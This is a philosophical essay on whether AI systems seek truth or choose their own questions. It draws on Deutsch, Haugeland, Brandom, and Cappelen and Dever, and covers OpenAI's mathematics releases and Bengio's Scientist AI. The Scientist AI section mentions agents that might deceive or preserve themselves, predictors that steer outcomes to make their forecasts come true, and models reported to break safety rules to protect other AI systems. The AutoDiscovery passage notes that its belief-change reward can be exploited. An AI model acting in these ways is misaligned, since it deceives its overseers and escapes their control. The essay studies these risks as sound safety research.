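The physicist David Deutsch shares Popper's view that thinking begins with a problem, and holds that a machine that thinks as people do would have to choose its own problems. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that such a machine would also have to be able to disobey, since a program that can only pursue the goals its makers give it isn't free to follow an idea that leads away from those goals. In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch to imagine a future model that had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain which problems it had thought about and why it chose them. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

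Deutsch's demand is too strong as a condition for inquiry. Many doctoral students, like Inspector Morse, get their question from somebody else. Great mathematicians don't always invent their problems either. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it. Deutsch could fairly reply that Wiles chose to spend years on it and could have given it up. But the demand is then about choosing problems rather than inventing them, and it seems a better test of independence of mind than of whether someone is trying to find out the truth.

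OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows how much a system can achieve without meeting the demand. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 percent of the problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day later.

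An earlier group of results had the same division of labor. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents new results on ten problems that mathematicians already cared about, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. The model then turned each argument into a proof that a program can check.

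These systems solve problems, and they probably also search. To prove a hard theorem, a model usually has to work out whether a special case holds, which intermediate result would be enough, and whether a promising approach has a counterexample. Nobody put those questions in the prompt, so the model may have been inquiring while it worked on each problem. But people compiled the list of 4,000 problems and decided that they deserved an answer. As solutions become easier to produce, deciding which problems deserve one will make up more of the remaining work in mathematics.

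Most research agents also work toward goals that people set. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss The AI Scientist, which writes whole research papers, and AlphaEvolve, which improves programs to raise a score. Both choose their own subgoals, but people define the research area or the score, which stays fixed. AutoDiscovery's users give it a dataset but no research goal. It proposes a hypothesis, states how strongly it believes the hypothesis, runs an analysis on the data and states its belief again. Its reward is the size of the change in its stated belief, so it spends more effort on lines of investigation that have produced larger changes.

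The table separates the choices that "asking its own questions" can refer to.

| | Who chose the subject | Who chose the question | Who chose the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-discovery games | Researchers | Researchers | The model |
| OpenAI's October release | People | People | The model |
| AutoDiscovery | People, by supplying the data | The agent | The agent |
| The doctor | Nobody, since the outbreak came to her | The doctor | The doctor |

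By this measure AutoDiscovery is close to the doctor, who didn't pick her subject either, but they choose their questions differently. The doctor asks what causes the disease because people are ill, and she would drop a surprising fact about the villages' roof tiles if it had no bearing on the illness. AutoDiscovery would investigate the roof tiles instead if that changed its beliefs more than studying the disease did.

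When an AI system is rewarded for finding results that change its beliefs, its choice of questions depends partly on how well it revises them. If it abandons a sound conclusion because one of several reasons for it no longer holds, or if its beliefs drift for no reason, it earns a reward as if it had made a discovery. If its beliefs are entrenched, a result that should change them substantially will barely do so, and the system will move on to other questions.

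## Whether seeking truth requires caring about it

The doctor's patients matter to her, and nothing comparable seems to matter to AutoDiscovery. Because of differences like this, some philosophers think no machine of the present kind seeks truth, however well it revises its beliefs or chooses its experiments. In their view, better performance wouldn't make anything matter to it.

### Whether anything matters to a computer

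In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that he meant computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that experience could enlarge or diminish it.

He applied the idea to science in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis. Scientists take a risk that astrologers avoid, because their theories allow only some of the results that an experiment could produce. An experiment can therefore conflict with the theory, but this leads to progress only if somebody tries to resolve the conflict. Haugeland concluded that a person who didn't care about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. Applied to machines, the argument is:

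1. Seeking truth requires a commitment to resolving conflicts between what one thinks and what one finds.
2. Only a being to which something matters can have such a commitment.
3. Nothing matters to a computer.
4. So no computer seeks truth.

The first premise seems right. The research agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often obtained a result and then ignored it, much as Haugeland would have expected. But some models ignore conflicts less than others, and training can make models better at looking for them, so computers are not all equally indifferent in this way.

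Haugeland's case for the other premises depends on responsibility. A scientist's ordinary responsibility is to try to make theory and observation agree. If she fails for long enough, she also has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland was confident that computers can't take responsibility for what they value and do. He said that people can refuse to follow a rule they are given, but a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority.

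This compares the two at different levels. A language model has to do the arithmetic its weights require, just as the doctor's neurons have to obey the laws of physics. At the level of instructions, though, models do decline requests. Haugeland might answer that they are only following a higher-priority rule, though he thought it "absurd, and even vile" to say the same of a person who refuses out of conscience. He may be right about both, but we would need a reason to treat them differently besides one being a computer.

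In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea into a distinction between two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at. Judgment is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and Smith added that it is accountable to the situation it deals with. He expected AI to produce reckoning systems that change the world but saw nothing in the field that approached judgment. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his view that genuine intelligence requires being "committed to the world as world", and not just to one's representations of it.

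Suppose the doctor's records sort patients by village, but the disease follows a trade route that runs through parts of several villages. A reckoner could keep comparing villages forever, while a person with judgment would suspect that "village" was the wrong category, because she is trying to understand the sick people rather than the records.

New proofs and discoveries by AI systems don't refute Smith, since he expected reckoning to be powerful. He called judgment dispassionate, so he can't have meant that it consists of strong feeling. If commitment to the world makes someone change her categories when they fail, researchers can at least test whether a machine does the same by giving it badly sorted records.

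### Where a seeker's goals come from

Someone who grants that a model pursues a question might still say that the question is never really its own:

1. A seeker has its own goal of finding the answer.
2. A model's goals come from its trainers and users.
3. A goal that comes from somebody else isn't one's own.
4. So a model only carries out other people's search for truth.

The third premise would disqualify people too. Natural selection made children curious, and their parents and teachers then directed that curiosity toward subjects such as fractions and volcanoes. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) makes this comparison and points out that interests instilled by parents can still be the child's own. It adds that a model can choose some goals. If a user shows ChatGPT a chess position and asks it to choose between playing to win and playing to lose, it can do so and play accordingly.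 ChatGPT makes the choice only because the user asked, but people also have many interests that they never chose for the sake of some further interest.

Haugeland drew a related distinction between derivative and original meaning. A map's meaning is derivative, because the map is about a city only if people use it that way. He believed human thought has original meaning. Cappelen and Dever doubt that people differ so much from machines in this respect. In their example, Alex can think that quarks come in three colors only because she learned the words from other people, who had already given them their meaning.

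The argument from borrowed goals is more persuasive if it concerns what happens to a goal after it is acquired. A girl whose father taught her to love geology can later question that interest, argue with him about it or take up music. When developers retrain a model, it gets whatever goals the new training produces, and nobody has to persuade it. The model is therefore less independent than the girl, but this doesn't show that it lacks the goal before then, just as a person whom a cult will indoctrinate next year can still be curious today.

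We also call a person's interest in a question borrowed when it ends as soon as whoever prompted it stops paying attention. A student who stops thinking about a problem once the teacher seems satisfied never made it his own. By that standard, a model that stops when the user seems pleased has only borrowed her question. If it goes on to find that the question rests on a mistake, and tells her so, it has made the question more its own, even though she supplied it.

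### Answering for what one says

The philosopher Robert Brandom treats assertion as a way of taking on responsibility. If the doctor asserts that mold causes the disease, she allows others to repeat it on her authority. In return, she has to give reasons if they challenge her, and she has to accept what follows from her claim. Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it can't tell that being red rules out being green. Someone could use this account to argue as follows:

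1. Seeking truth involves asserting answers.
2. Asserting an answer means taking responsibility for it, by giving reasons and bearing the cost of error.
3. A language model can't take responsibility for anything.
4. So a language model can't seek truth.

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that what models write does not count as knowledge, because the models lack normative commitment and reflective control over their own thinking. It proposes leaving that control to people. The argument draws on Peirce and on Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom developed.

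Unlike the parrot, a language model can give reasons, work out what a claim implies and withdraw the claim when someone refutes it. It does these things unreliably, as Park and colleagues found when they withdrew one of several reasons for an answer. But people are unreliable at them too, so a model's unreliability doesn't show that it can't take part.

A model doesn't bear the consequences of its errors, because it has no savings or reputation that it could care about losing. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That seems right, since somebody has to pay the compensation and a chatbot can't.

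Inquiry doesn't require personal consequences for being wrong, however. An astronomer who knows she will die tonight, and that nobody will read her last calculation, can still want to get it right. The prospect of consequences can even make someone a worse inquirer. The doctor, having blamed the mold in public, has a motive to explain away contrary cases. Consequences still help an inquiry, because they make people more careful about what they tell others and give others a reason to trust them.

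The first premise is also doubtful. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who thinks that models produce meaningful sentences but don't assert them, because the standard for their output is plausibility, not truth. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also talk a great deal of nonsense, yet most theorists still think people aim at truth. Their answer doesn't settle the matter, since a particular model's training may reward plausibility over truth. But even if Borg is right, a model could investigate without asserting anything, as a dog does when it looks for its ball.

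### Seeking truth in company

The Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn't seek truth, people do* argues that truth-seeking is personal and social. Each person has to test her own convictions, but she is badly placed to notice her own mistakes, so she needs people who disagree with her. The essay takes this from Mill, and its main example is his campaign for women's rights. In 1867 he proposed replacing "man" with "person" in a voting bill. He lost, but his opponents had to defend their claims about women's nature in public, where others could examine them.

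The essay doesn't set out its argument formally, but it needs something like this:

1. Seeking truth means testing one's own convictions in exchanges with others.
2. An AI system has no convictions to test and is not a party to such exchanges.
3. So an AI system can't seek truth and can only help or hinder the people who do.

Cosmos Institute concludes that we should judge AI by its effect on these exchanges. A system can act as an oracle whose answers nobody may question, or it can bring disagreements into the open. The essay's example of the second approach is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to disputed posts. A note becomes more visible if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. The institute admits that notes can arrive late, and that the search for common ground may sideline unusual views.

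This is good advice, but the first premise doesn't exclude machines, and the essay gives little support for the second. If a model points out a gap in the doctor's argument and gives up its objection because she fills the gap, it seems to have taken part in the exchange. Smolin and Wilder's experiments also suggest that capable models have something like convictions, at least about single decisions.

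Cosmos Institute could reply that people learn from "lives different from our own", and a model has no life to draw on. That matters a great deal for questions like marriage law in Mill's time, when the missing evidence included the experience of married women, which a machine couldn't have supplied. It matters much less for finding out what makes grain moldy. A worse problem is that a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots, so their agreement could be little better evidence than one copy's opinion.

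### Caring as a feeling and as a pattern of control

Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite extreme, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their claim that ChatGPT can believe things, desire things and "wonder about things". If that is true, ChatGPT has questioning attitudes, which settles the dispute.

Their argument from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions is meant to establish desires as well as beliefs. A critic might object that it can't have desires because it feels no pleasure. They have three replies:

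- Many desires come without pleasure. Josh wants to run another 50-kilometer race, but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done it.
- Pleasure may be only a state that motivates action, which a machine could have in its own way.
- If desire does require felt pleasure, ChatGPT must feel pleasure, because it evidently has desires.

The first reply is good, but the third could be used to prove almost anything. It concludes that ChatGPT has whatever a critic says desire requires. The critic can argue just as validly that ChatGPT lacks desire because it lacks pleasure. Which argument to accept therefore depends on how far we should trust the original observation. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human, which is a reason to trust the observation less. Cappelen and Dever write that they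 are far more confident that ChatGPT understands questions than they are in any of their philosophical arguments.

They also argue that ChatGPT came to aim at truth through its training. Millions of people wrote the training text, mostly intending to say true things, and training preserved whatever helped the network produce similar text. They compare this to a child who picks up the habit of telling the truth from the people around her. But a network trained this way also picks up the common mistakes of the people who wrote the text.

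Cappelen and Dever say they aren't functionalists, meaning their case doesn't assume that mental states consist in what those states do. A functional account of caring is a separate view and is easier to test. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. According to Tim Schroeder, desire also typically draws one's attention to relevant information. On such an account, someone cares about the truth if she notices signs of error and works to correct the errors even when it would be easier not to.

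A scientist who has measured the same enzyme four hundred times may be bored and feel no wonder, but still stop to recalibrate the instrument when a reading drifts. She is plainly trying to get the right value, so caring about truth can't require excitement. Haugeland and Smith could agree, because they were talking about commitment. But her commitment seems to consist largely in what she does when the reading drifts. Haugeland might say that she also has something at stake, such as her reputation. Yet if she still recalibrated the day before she retired, knowing nobody would ever check the result, we would think she cared about the truth more than we had realized.

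A research team is a harder case for the view that seeking requires a single mind with feelings. A thousand physicists may spend ten years measuring a particle's mass, though none of them understands the whole experiment. The team looked for the answer, but it has no feelings beyond those of its members. Haugeland would say that the members supply the concern. But even if some of them care only about their salaries, the team's procedures will still catch many of their mistakes. For instance, teams often hide the final number from the analysts until the method is settled, so that nobody can steer toward a value they like.

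But procedures catch only the kinds of error somebody foresaw. If the detector does something strange that no procedure covers, and every member is indifferent, nobody will look into it. This is the best support for Haugeland I can find in these cases. It suggests that a seeker's concern has to extend to problems nobody listed in advance, though it doesn't follow that the concern must be a feeling.

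Suppose a coding agent loses some reward for every extra test it runs, and its answers would pass review without one. If it still runs another test when it notices that two results disagree, that is some evidence that it is seeking the right answer and not just the reward. The extra test may also be a habit left over from earlier training. Researchers could check by varying the circumstances in which the agent works. If the testing were only a habit, the agent would run just as many tests when its results agreed. An agent that cared about the answer would run more tests when an error was likely or serious, and stop once it had resolved the conflict.

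If the agent passed, I would say it cared about the truth in the way that inquiry requires. Enough further training with the same penalty would probably remove the behavior, but that wouldn't show that the agent had never cared. A laboratory that punished the bored scientist for every recalibration might eventually change her too, and she would still have cared before it did.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a machine that estimates what is true without wanting anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this "Scientist AI" as an alternative to agents that might deceive people or try to preserve themselves. The design has since changed, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out a detailed version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026).

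Its central part, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, by the organization developing the system, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. The Predictor should approximate

P(y | x, D),

the probability of the statement y, given the context x and a fixed set of data D.

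Bengio and colleagues rely on two main ideas to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is to label the training data by source. If the internet filled with the sentence "The Earth is flat", ordinary training would make a model more likely to repeat it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that their system would learn only that certain people wrote this. The Predictor would judge the Earth's shape separately, using all the evidence, including measurements. Labeling should also keep it from adopting the goals that people express in the text. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives may explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems.

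The second idea is that training must not depend on what happens after somebody uses a prediction. In LawZero's example, a footballer who plays for Brazil has to predict the result of a match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a loss and then playing badly. A Predictor rewarded for how its forecasts turned out might also learn to make them come true. So the developers train it only on data that already exist, though it may still answer questions about the effects of its own predictions.

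Bengio and colleagues call the resulting system disinterested, and define its honesty as being calibrated, fair and non-strategic. An honest Predictor can therefore be wrong, if its data are poor. They also prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the training target about equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they haven't measured them for a working system. They also specify what data labeling has to achieve, but don't give a finished method for it.

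It is unclear whether the system would seek truth even if it worked as planned. LawZero writes that the Predictor is "not really a scientist" and compares it to a network of theories that people can query. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the system performs no experiments and has no desire for new understanding. If two theories fit all the past data equally well, it averages their predictions without looking for evidence to decide between them.

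Suppose the mold theory and the water theory are equally probable. The mold theory gives a 90 percent chance that families with dry barns stayed well, and the water theory gives a 50 percent chance. The Predictor would answer 70 percent, which is right on that evidence, while the doctor would visit those families to find out whether they stayed well.

So the Predictor is a very good instrument, and its developers say much the same. It has no stake in which theory is true, and a good judge or scientist shouldn't either. But a good scientist also wants to find out which theory is true, and the Predictor does nothing to find out. Its developers select it for accuracy, as a manufacturer selects accurate thermometers, and if they gave it poor data, it wouldn't look for better data.

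Another part of the design, the Explainer, complicates the verdict. For a hard question, it proposes intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. A mathematician who did this would be inquiring, so the two parts together may do some of what an inquirer does, but only when somebody asks and with the information they already have.

Fornasiere and colleagues don't want human scientists to be like this. They think people's interests rightly shape the questions science asks, and that people can't be responsible without this partiality. They aren't yet sure AI can handle such responsibility, so they want to build a system that doesn't need it.

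In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio went further and said that the same honest predictor could become part of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice or arrive in time to matter. The July paper keeps any agency in separate, inspectable code around the Predictor, and its proof doesn't cover such agents.

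That code could work out which observation would best distinguish the two theories, send someone to the dry barns and give the result to the Predictor. The Predictor would still be an instrument, like the doctor's mold test, but the whole system would be looking for the cause of the disease, as the physicists looked for the mass of their particle. Anyone with access could read the code that kept the system looking.
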